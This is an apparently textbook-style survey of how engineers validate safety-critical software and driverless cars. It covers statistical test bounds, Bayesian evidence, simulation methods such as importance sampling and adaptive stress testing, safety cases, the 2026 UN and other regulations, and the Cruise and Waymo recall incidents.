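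A single failure raises the number of runs needed for the 1-in-100 claim from 299 to 473, provided nobody changes the software afterwards. If the developers fix the bug, they are testing a different program. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warn in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fix can introduce a new fault of any severity, so the cautious course is to restart the count from zero.

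#### What the Remote Agent's tests could show

By the higher count, the Remote Agent's planner was tested on 289 cases. If it had passed that many cases drawn at random from real use, the team could have claimed with 95 percent confidence that it failed less than 1.03 percent of the time.

The team could not make this claim because engineers had chosen the cases to cover particular values and pairs of values. Extreme values appeared more often in the tests than they would in flight, which probably made the tests harder in some respects. But the cases left out turns longer than 20 minutes, which made them easier in others. The planner's failure rate in flight could therefore have been higher or lower than in the tests. The selection was still sensible for finding bugs, since most runs in a random sample would have tested ordinary plans.

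Random sampling would not have reliably found the failures either. The team estimated that about 0.5 percent of start times would fail in the final mission profile. At that rate, a random sample of 289 start times would have had a 23 percent chance of missing them all.

Similar runs also provide less evidence than the formula assumes. Suppose 300 clean runs consist of 30 situations, each repeated ten times with tiny changes that never affect the outcome. They count as only 30 independent runs, which limit the failure probability to 9.5 percent instead of 1 percent. Failures can also come in groups. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) accounts for this and finds that consecutive failures increase the amount of further testing required.

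### Failure rates per hour

Software that controls an aircraft runs continuously, so engineers usually state its failure rate per hour. If the rate is a constant λ, the chance of no failure in t hours is e^(−λt), and the testing time required is

t = −ln(1 − C) / λ

Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than λ times per hour takes about 3/λ hours of operation without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Testing for that would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for a single aircraft flying continuously. They calculate that meeting the requirement would still leave roughly a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

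In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed how a requirement for a whole flight translates into one for each input that the software processes. If K is the number of inputs per hour and p the failure probability per input, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt)

A flight control program that processes ten inputs per second handles 360,000 in a ten-hour flight. If it may fail on only one flight in a billion, its probability of failing on any one input, p, can be at most 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. A program at that limit would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to about 114 years.

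#### Shortcuts that do not work

One possible shortcut is to track how quickly a program improves as developers remove bugs, then predict its future reliability. Butler and Finelli applied this to six programs from an earlier experiment. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six recorded stages of debugging. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, but finding the twenty-third would take about 340,000 years, because by then the program would hardly ever fail.

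Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Developers tend to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less.

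Another possible shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution per second, that is a failure probability of about 1 in 100 million per hour. But if the failures are not independent, the probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

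Knight and Leveson had already tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that one reason is that some inputs are difficult for everyone, so a failure in one version makes a failure in another more likely. To show that joint failures are rare enough, testers would have to measure them directly, which takes as long as testing a single program to the same standard.

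#### Systems that make few decisions

Butler and Finelli's argument is weaker for programs that make few decisions and run quickly. They calculate that a program with one input per day, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need 1.32 years of testing instead of 1.14 million. They consider this speedup of little use for flight control, but it matters for planners.

Perseverance's planner, for example, runs about 16 times a day. If a mission allowed an average of at most one failure in ten years, the planner could fail once in 58,400 runs. Demonstrating this with 95 percent confidence would take about 175,000 runs without a failure, or 61 days of computer time at 30 seconds each. The computing is feasible, but someone would also have to generate 175,000 realistic starting conditions and make sure the oracle judged every result correctly.

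Littlewood and Strigini reviewed their earlier conclusions in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and made a similar point. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, so doubts about the test equipment and the oracle had become the more important limit. They also corrected readers who thought their earlier work had set a fixed limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence, though they still believed that some requirements were well beyond it.

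### How far a car would have to drive

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same calculation to driverless cars. They worked at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so p per mile is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

Autonomous cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

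This calculation covers the most favourable case, in which no deaths occur. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed to measure the death rate to within 20 percent, and the distance needed to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that autonomous cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers, if they are.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
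|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, with no such events in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% below the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The fleet of 100 cars would need about 500 years to drive the last distance given for deaths. If the cars were much safer than human drivers, it would take less driving to show that they are safer, but measuring their death rate would take longer because there would be fewer deaths to count.

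In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers, Jones (2025) called the calculation that driving 8.8 billion miles would take 400 years "just silly" because it assumes only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, but a fleet of that size means the cars are already in widespread use. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot drive far enough *before* release, and a larger fleet doesn't change that unless the company can afford to build it only for testing.

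### Adding what engineers already know

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only miles driven. Before a car reaches the road, its developers have reviewed its design, tested its parts and run simulations. With Bayesian methods, an engineer can use this earlier evidence to estimate how likely different failure rates are, then update those probabilities with the test results.

The simplest case shows how little a clean record adds by itself. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if an engineer starts with no information about the failure rate and sees the software run for t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

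t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Based on the test alone, an engineer who has seen a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure can expect a one-half chance of another 1,000. For the same chance of a billion more, the engineer would first have to observe a billion. Any stronger claim has to come from what the engineer believed before the test.

#### A prior belief in a safe car

Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, in which engineers can state a partial belief instead of giving a probability for every possible failure rate. An engineer might say only, "I am 90 percent confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver." Many probability distributions fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

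For a record without deaths, the least favourable distribution puts a probability of 90 percent exactly on the engineering goal, ε, and 10 percent just above the limit, p, that the car must meet. If θ is the initial confidence in the goal, the odds that the car meets the limit after n clean miles are approximately

θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

If the engineer is 90 percent confident at the start (θ = 0.9), the odds are 9 to 1. To reach 95 percent confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, the test only has to multiply them by 2.1. With p at the human death rate and ε a hundred times lower, this takes 69 million miles instead of 275 million. If the engineer is only 10 percent confident at the start, the test has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

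The method also helps a lot with less demanding targets. If engineers are 90 percent confident that a farm vehicle fails less than once in 10,000 miles, they need about 830 failure-free miles to claim with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 miles. Without that prior confidence, they would need 2,995.

The weakness is that most of the final confidence comes from the starting belief rather than the driving. If a development method has succeeded on all n previous products and engineers know nothing else about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it will succeed again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). A 90 percent probability requires eight earlier successes. In the car example, a success is a car at least 100 times safer than a human driver, and demonstrating that by driving alone would take about 27 billion miles for each of the eight.

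Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence could come from simple safety components, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify them by conventional methods. Such a component is a reasonable source of some prior confidence. But it can't justify 90 percent confidence in the whole car if it shares a faulty sensor with the driving software or if the car has no safe place to stop.

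The method can also require more driving than the ordinary one. Zhao and colleagues considered a record with 43 deaths and a claim that the death rate is 20 percent below the human rate. An engineer who started with 90 percent confidence in the goal would need 79 billion miles to support that claim, compared with 5 billion in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Once the record includes deaths, the least favourable distribution no longer puts most of its probability on the goal, and ruling out a rate just above the limit takes much more driving.

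### When the software or the road changes

All these calculations assume that the same system drives throughout. But developers of driverless cars often change the software, and Koopman (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that any update may invalidate earlier experience. An update that improves braking for pedestrians may also make the car brake unnecessarily for plastic bags, and miles driven before the update provide no evidence about whether it does.

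Throwing away all the earlier miles would be too strict, since most of the car hasn't changed. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much new driving is necessary if the old version drove 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95 percent confidence in the earlier example. The answer depends on how sure the engineers are that the new version is no worse:

- If they are certain, no new miles are necessary.
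- If they are 99 percent sure, the new version needs about 19 million miles.
- If they are 80 percent sure, it needs about 170 million miles.

The last result is more than the old version needed with no record at all, because the engineers started with 90 percent confidence in the old version's design. They have said only that the new version is probably no worse, which leaves a 20 percent chance that it is worse. More miles in the old version can't reduce that chance. In practice, engineers would usually also have direct evidence about the new version's design, and including it would lower the requirement.

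The calculation shows that a team's confidence in an update can matter more than the miles driven with the previous version. Regression tests, which repeat old tests on new software, are therefore valuable even though they don't measure the failure rate, because they help justify the claim that the new version is no worse. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) still considers some road testing necessary for every software version, because reliability doesn't always improve from one version to the next.

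Changes in the surroundings raise the same problem. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city with unchanged software. The engineers are 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous. In the paper's numerical example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving eventually adds almost no evidence. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

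Another approach is to expand use gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work by Bishop and colleagues in which each period of safe operation supports a prediction about the next, so starting with a small fleet limits the risk while evidence accumulates. This makes better use of the miles driven, but early passengers still travel before the evidence is complete.

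### Counting crashes instead of deaths

Testers can use more common events, such as crashes, as evidence about rare ones, such as deaths. Showing that a driverless car has reported crashes no more often than human drivers takes only 1.6 million miles without one, compared with 275 million for deaths. If the car has far fewer crashes and injuries than human drivers, it will probably cause fewer deaths too.

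The inference depends on the ratio of minor to fatal crashes. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for each death, by Kalra and Paddock's figures. A driverless car might avoid most low-speed collisions but occasionally fail to recognise a lorry across a fast road. If it had half as many crashes as human drivers, but each was three times as likely to kill someone, it would cause 50 percent more deaths.

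Disengagements, in which a human safety driver takes control, are more common than crashes. Zhao and colleagues advise against basing safety claims on trends in disengagements. Disengagements may fall because the software has improved, but they may also fall because safety drivers have become less cautious or the company has moved its cars to easier roads.

The human crash figures used for comparison also need care. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25 percent of injuries and 60 percent of crashes go unreported, and they note that the death rate had been 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Koopman warns that companies can choose a favourable comparison, for example between their cars' record in low-risk conditions and a human average that includes dangerous ones.

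#### Waymo's driverless miles

Waymo's driverless taxis have driven enough miles to compare their injury crashes with those of human drivers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared driverless trips up to the end of January 2025 with human driving in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published the study after peer review.

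Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag opened, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Those with a reported injury were 96 percent less common (95 percent confidence interval, 87 to 99 percent). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less common, and none of the eleven crash types was significantly more common.

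This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injured fewer people than human drivers would have in the same areas. The researchers work for Waymo and the company supplied the mileage, but the crash data come from reports that federal regulators require. Separating the results by crash type also partly addresses Koopman's concern that a good average can hide a particular danger, such as one to cyclists.

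The study cannot show whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had an average of 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles. A car as dangerous as the average human driver would have a 54 percent chance of covering that distance without a death. Showing that the cars cause fewer deaths would take 275 million miles if nobody died, about 435 million with one death, and about 578 million with two.

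These counts normally include crashes that another driver caused. Jones argues that since most fatal crashes involve two cars and most cars have human drivers, there is a good chance that the driverless car was not at fault. Leaving out such crashes only for driverless cars would bias the comparison, because human drivers are also hit by others. The fairest method is to count every crash for both driverless and human-driven cars, or to apply the same test of fault to both.

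The result does not automatically apply to other places, later software or other companies. It is an average over all the versions Waymo used during the period, so a fault in the newest version would have had little effect on it. A company with a different car can learn from Waymo's methods but cannot use Waymo's safety record as evidence that its own car is safe.

### Making failures more frequent in simulation

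In a simulator, testers can create dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to happen on a real road, but a test made up only of dangerous situations exaggerates the failure rate. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each simulated failure a weight that reflects how often its situation would occur in real use.

Let p(x) be the probability of a situation x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. After n simulated runs, the estimated failure probability is

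(1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it succeeds, and Σ adds the results of all the runs. If a situation is 1,000 times as common in the test as in traffic, each failure in it counts as one thousandth of a failure.

#### A worked case

Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in one of every 1,000 encounters, and the driverless car fails in 10 percent of those encounters and no others. Its true probability of failure per encounter is 0.001 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000.

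Plain simulation draws encounters at their natural frequency. If μ is the failure probability and r the desired relative error (the standard error divided by μ), the number of runs is

n = (1 − μ) / (μr²)

For μ = 0.0001 and r = 0.1, this is 0.9999 / (0.0001 × 0.01), or about a million runs, about 100 of which would fail.

With importance sampling, the testers simulate only encounters with hard braking. These are 1,000 times as common in the test as in traffic, so every failure has a weight of 0.001. About 10 percent of the runs fail, and because the weights are equal, the same formula applies with 0.1 in place of μ. The testers therefore need 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.01), or 900 runs. About 90 of them will fail, so the estimated failure rate is 90 × 0.001 / 900, which is again 1 in 10,000.

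The method saves more than 99.9 percent of the runs here, but only because the testers knew where all the failures were. Suppose the car also fails in one of every 5,000 ordinary encounters. Its true failure probability is then about 3 in 10,000, but the test still gives 1 in 10,000 because it includes no ordinary encounters. The calculated error stays at 10 percent, so the testers could not tell from the result that the estimate is too low.

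To guard against this, they could make half of the 900 runs ordinary encounters. Each hard-braking failure would then have a weight of 0.002, and each ordinary failure a weight of about 2. The 450 ordinary runs would have only about a 9 percent chance of including a failure. If they included none, the estimate would usually still be near 1 in 10,000, but one failure would raise it to about 23 in 10,000, nearly eight times the true value. The estimate is right on average but likely to be misleading in any single test, so testers should check whether a few heavily weighted failures dominate the result.

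### Searching for the most likely failure

Importance sampling needs a good idea of where the failures are. Adaptive stress testing looks for them with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score. The program controls the chance events in a simulation, such as sensor errors and the movements of other vehicles:

1. At each step, it chooses the next disturbance.
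2. It loses points according to how unlikely that disturbance is, measured by the logarithm of its probability.
3. At the end, it receives a large reward if the system failed. If not, it loses points according to how far the system was from failing.
4. It repeats the simulation, gradually favouring choices that led to higher scores.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely sequence that causes a failure gets the highest score. For example, a collision might require either five independent disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each or two with a probability of 0.001 each. The first sequence has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the second 1 in a million, so the program scores the first higher, even though it has more events.

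Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, used the method on a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close and was designed to replace the existing system, TCAS. They searched encounters between two aircraft and among several for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The method found more near collisions than random simulation did, and the ones it found were more likely to occur.

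The search only had to control the simulator's random choices and did not need access to the system's internal state, so testers can use the method on software whose code they can't inspect. A later extension runs two systems side by side and searches for encounters in which ACAS X fails but TCAS succeeds. This can reveal situations in which a replacement performs worse, which a comparison of average failure rates could hide.

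Adaptive stress testing does not measure how often a system fails. The most likely failure may account for only a small part of the total risk if there are thousands of slightly less likely ones. If the search finds no failures, there may be none, or the search may have missed them. The formula for clean runs doesn't apply here because the search didn't choose its runs at random.

#### Dense reinforcement learning

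In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues combined a learned search with importance sampling. They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres around a driverless car, such as cutting in front of it, when this was likely to cause a crash. The rest of the time, the simulated drivers behaved like drivers in recorded traffic.

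Changing the traffic only at critical moments limits how widely the weights of runs vary. A run's weight is the product of the weights at every step. If a drive has 100 steps and each has a weight of either 0.9 or 1.1, the product can be anywhere from 0.00003 to almost 14,000, and a few runs can dominate the estimate. Steps at which the simulated drivers behave normally have a weight of 1, so they don't affect the product.

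Critical moments are so rare that an ordinary learning program would spend almost all its training on uneventful driving. The researchers therefore removed the uneventful steps from the training data and joined the critical ones. They tested a real car on motorway and urban test tracks while a computer added simulated vehicles around it. They report that the method estimated the crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving in the same traffic would have.

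*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki and colleagues, 2025) trains a diffusion model, the kind of program often used to generate images, to produce sequences of states that end in failure. The model learns from each round of simulations to get closer to failure in the next. In tests on simulated robots, it found more kinds of failure than earlier methods, with fewer runs. This addresses the danger in the worked case, where the testers knew about hard braking but missed the failures in ordinary traffic.

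#### The traffic model sets the limit

All these methods depend on a model of how often events happen in the real world. Importance sampling uses it to calculate the weights, and adaptive stress testing uses it to identify likely failures. In the worked case, if drivers brake hard once in 500 encounters instead of the assumed once in 1,000, the true failure probability is twice the estimate. Running a million more simulations with the same assumed rate would reduce the sampling error but would not correct this one.

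Recorded traffic can help correct such frequencies, but rare events are the hardest to measure. If an event never occurs in the recordings, the model may give it a probability of zero, and no weighting can correct that. People may also behave differently around driverless cars, for example by stepping into the road because they expect the car to stop. The model has to include these reactions, which may change as people get used to the cars.

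## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to deploy

Before deployment, someone has to combine the results of testing and analysis, work out what they depend on, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers often set out their reasoning in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### A safety case for a driverless shuttle

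A safety case contains a claim, an argument for it, evidence and assumptions. The invented example below covers one hazard for a driverless shuttle on a university campus. Its operating domain is a fixed route in daylight, without snow, at speeds up to 20 km/h.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On this route, the shuttle does not expose pedestrians to an unreasonable risk of a collision |
| Argument | The shuttle detects people at least 15 metres ahead and can stop within 7 metres |
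| Evidence | In 299 track runs, the shuttle detected a moving dummy at 15 metres or more and stopped in time |
| Assumptions | The shuttle can brake at 4 metres per second squared, and nothing hides people beside the route |

The stopping distance is vd for the delay plus v²/2a for the braking, as with the descending aircraft's pull-up. At 20 km/h (5.56 metres per second) with a half-second delay, the shuttle travels 2.8 metres before braking and 3.9 metres while braking, just under 7 metres in all.

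The first frost makes one of the assumptions false. The operating domain excludes snow but not ice, and on ice the shuttle might brake at only 1 metre per second squared. It would then need 18 metres to stop, but it is sure to detect someone only within 15 metres. The results of the 299 track runs would still be accurate, but they would no longer support the claim. The operator could suspend the service near freezing or limit the shuttle to 10 km/h, so that it can stop on ice in just over 5 metres. The other assumption fails if a delivery van parks beside the route and somebody steps out from behind it 5 metres ahead of the shuttle.

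The case also omits the risk that hard braking will harm passengers. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle engineering company, includes this risk in its hazards for low-speed automated vehicles, along with harm from the doors and from an assault or medical emergency on board. Suppose standing passengers can keep their balance only if the shuttle brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared or less. Every emergency stop that counted as a success in the pedestrian tests could then make a standing passenger fall. Stopping from 20 km/h at that gentler rate takes 13 metres, which leaves little margin. Also reducing the top speed to 15 km/h shortens the distance to about 8 metres.

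Even with these corrections, the team still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The 299 clean runs show with 95 percent confidence that the shuttle fails less than once in 100 encounters. If 20 people a year step out in front of it, that failure rate still allows up to one collision every five years. If the university will accept no more than one collision every 50 years, the failure probability must be below 1 in 1,000, and showing this with the same confidence takes 2,995 clean runs.

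### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, calls a limit like the university's an acceptance criterion, and the amount of testing needed to show that the system meets it a validation target. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. ISO (2022) explains that a system that relies on sensing its surroundings can also behave dangerously without any such fault. For example, the shuttle's laser scanner might work as specified but register a cloud of steam as a solid object, causing the shuttle to brake hard unnecessarily.

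ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers can test known hazardous scenarios and then change the design or restrict the operating domain. They have to look for unknown ones by exploring new conditions, and they can only argue that few remain. The frost began as an unknown hazardous scenario for the shuttle's developers, who can exclude it from the operating domain once they know about it.

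UL 4600, first published by the US standards organisation UL in 2020, covers the safety case as a whole. It contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes that developers have to consider, though they may explain why many of the items don't apply. It sets no pass mark for the vehicle. A reviewer using such a list would probably have asked about standing passengers. The standard also requires independent assessment and safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken during operation to check whether the claims in the safety case still hold. The shuttle's operator could count how often the shuttle first detects a person less than 7 metres ahead. Each such event would contradict the assumption that nothing hides people beside the route, usually before anyone is hurt.

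A safety case can also give false confidence, because its writers usually want to deploy the system. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft. One Nimrod was lost to a fire in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, and that its preparation had suffered from a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. An independent reviewer should therefore look for reasons the safety claim might be false, instead of only checking that every claim has a document attached.

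### The United Nations rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum that sets vehicle standards adopted two sets of rules for automated driving with nearly the same technical content. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains the legal difference. A UN Regulation, made under a 1958 agreement, binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. A global technical regulation, made under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China, is a template that each country can choose to put into its own law.

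GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, identifies document WP.29/2026/139 as the global technical regulation. The binding rules, due to become UN Regulation No. 185, are in WP.29/2026/137. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes them as provisions for approving vehicles, including cars, buses and lorries.

#### When the rules take effect

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the regulation would enter into force in about a month, and ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave the date as late July. But an official quoted in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) expected it to enter into force in January 2027.

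The binding regulation will enter into force on about 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object. The United Nations (2026) gave them six months to do so in a legal notice dated 30 July 2026. The Straits Times reports that there are 62 parties, so 13 would have to object to block the regulation, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote.

The global technical regulation has no comparable starting date for manufacturers. According to the US government's Federal Register notice, each country that signed the 1998 agreement should start its own process for adopting some or all of the regulation.

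#### What manufacturers have to show

Manufacturers must have a safety management system, the procedures and responsibilities a company uses to find and control risks from a vehicle's design to its retirement. Auditors check this system because the vehicle's safety after approval depends on it. For example, a company might submit an excellent car for approval but have no reliable way to check later software updates.

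The manufacturer also submits a safety case, supported by simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. Inside Global Tech reports that regulators will audit the manufacturer's choice of scenarios to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions, so they can question a missing scenario as well as a failed test. GlobalAutoRegs lists a clarification, proposed by the engineering society SAE, that would require a manufacturer whose car helped cause a collision during testing to find the cause and show how it had corrected the final system before approval.

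Simulated tests count only if the manufacturer can show that the simulator is credible. An amendment proposed in June, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools. Such documentation might have exposed the terrain missing from ispace's landing simulations, though a manufacturer can document only the limits it knows about.

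The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, supported the global technical regulation but criticised the draft's rules on simulation. It called them extremely prescriptive because some cover the qualifications of individual staff, and complained that they give no benchmark for sufficient validation. The complaint about staff is reasonable, since a qualified engineer can build a poor simulator. The lack of a benchmark is harder to fix, because if a regulator required a fixed number of simulated miles, a manufacturer could reach it by repeating easy ones.

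#### The competent and careful driver

Under the draft's general safety requirement, an automated vehicle must drive at least as safely as "a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance objected that nobody can currently measure this. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that leaves the choice of method to the manufacturer. The manufacturer may, for example, compare the vehicle with a model of a reference driver or define the behaviour expected of a careful driver, and the guidance gives neither preference.

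That choice can determine whether a crash counts as a failure. Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 110 km/h when another car, going 20 km/h slower, moves into its lane 8 metres ahead. A reference driver who takes 1.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs a gap of 8.9 metres to avoid a collision. By that standard, a careful driver would have crashed too, so the regulator may accept a crash if the driverless car reduced its severity. A reference driver who reacts in 0.7 seconds needs only 6.1 metres, so the same crash would count as a failure.

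The Alliance is therefore right that the phrase alone doesn't set a measurable threshold. Regulators could reduce the problem by publishing a reference driver for common situations such as this one. They would still need judgement where no simple model applies, such as in deciding how slowly a vehicle should pass children playing beside the road.

The Alliance also objected to a rule that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", because sensors can become blocked and other people behave unpredictably. Testing cannot prove in advance that a system will meet this rule, so the rule makes more sense as a way to judge individual crashes than as a condition for approval.

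### Other ways to set the threshold

European Union Regulation 2022/1426 sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Because these systems are complex, manufacturers must supplement performance tests with documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks. The regulation gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system meets this limit by driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need 34 years to do this, so in practice manufacturers have to rely on other evidence.

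Under Britain's draft safety principles, each authorised vehicle should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads should be safer with automated vehicles than without them (National Law Review, 2026). The government consulted on the ten principles from 17 June to 9 September 2026. They include obeying traffic law, responding to hazards and staying within the operating domain. They would also rule out a disproportionate increase in risk for any group of road users, so a company could not offset extra danger to cyclists with fewer injuries to car passengers.

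Any human data used for comparison should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. This can make the standard much stricter than one based on the average driver. Suppose other drivers cover 10 percent of all miles but account for 40 percent of deaths. The unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding drivers then account for 60 percent of deaths in 90 percent of the miles, a rate one third below the average. A driverless car that causes 20 percent fewer deaths per mile than the average driver would still cause 20 percent more than these drivers.

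California issues permits in stages, first for testing with a safety driver, then without one, and finally for deployment. Its rules of April 2026 require safety cases and a minimum test mileage. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles had proposed 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Human drivers cover about 527,000 miles for each reported crash, according to Kalra and Paddock's figures. A car that crashed five times as often would still have about a 62 percent chance of driving 50,000 miles without a crash. The threshold ensures that a company has some experience of real roads, but it provides little evidence that the car is as safe as a human driver.

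Manufacturers in California also have to report system failures that affect driving. In the DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template*, they list every cause that applies, from software and hardware to weather, roadworks and lost communication. Listing the causes is more useful than only counting the failures.

| Rules | Who decides | Main test for approval | Status in October 2026 |
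|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | National approval authorities | At least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, with no unreasonable risk | Due in force around 30 January 2027 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | National approval authorities | No unreasonable safety risk | In force |
| Britain's draft principles | Secretary of State | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and safer roads overall | Draft |
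| California's permit rules | Department of Motor Vehicles | Safety case and minimum test mileage | Adopted in April 2026 |

### Crashes that validation had not anticipated

Driverless-car companies in the United States have issued recalls after crashes exposed gaps in their validation. A recall is a formal correction of a safety defect, usually through a software update for these cars. The company must describe the defect and its remedy in a report to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

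#### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres.

Cruise said in its recall report that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Pulling over is often a sensible fallback after a side impact, because a car that stays in a traffic lane may cause another crash. In this case, pulling over caused further injury. Cruise's validation had not ensured that the car would recognise a person lying on the ground in its path and stay where it was.

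California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed their software so they would remain stationary after such a crash. The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a test of 5 million miles would have had only a 5 to 39 percent chance of including one. More driving was therefore an unreliable way to find the fault. A hazard analysis of when pulling over would be dangerous might have found it without any driving.

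Under the draft UN rules, a car stays stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directs otherwise. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation replied that such agents may take a long time to arrive in parts of the United States. The car could also be left on a railway crossing or beside a fire. The rule would have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, but a manufacturer still has to examine cases in which staying still is more dangerous than moving.

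#### Waymo in Phoenix

On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The pickup was angled across a turning lane and a traffic lane. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers, and nobody was hurt.

Waymo found that its software had mispredicted the pickup's movement because of the persistent mismatch between the directions of the two trucks. The company developed an update that corrected how its cars predicted the movement of towed vehicles. It began updating its fleet on 20 December, finished on 12 January, and formally recalled the earlier software, used in 444 vehicles, in February 2024.

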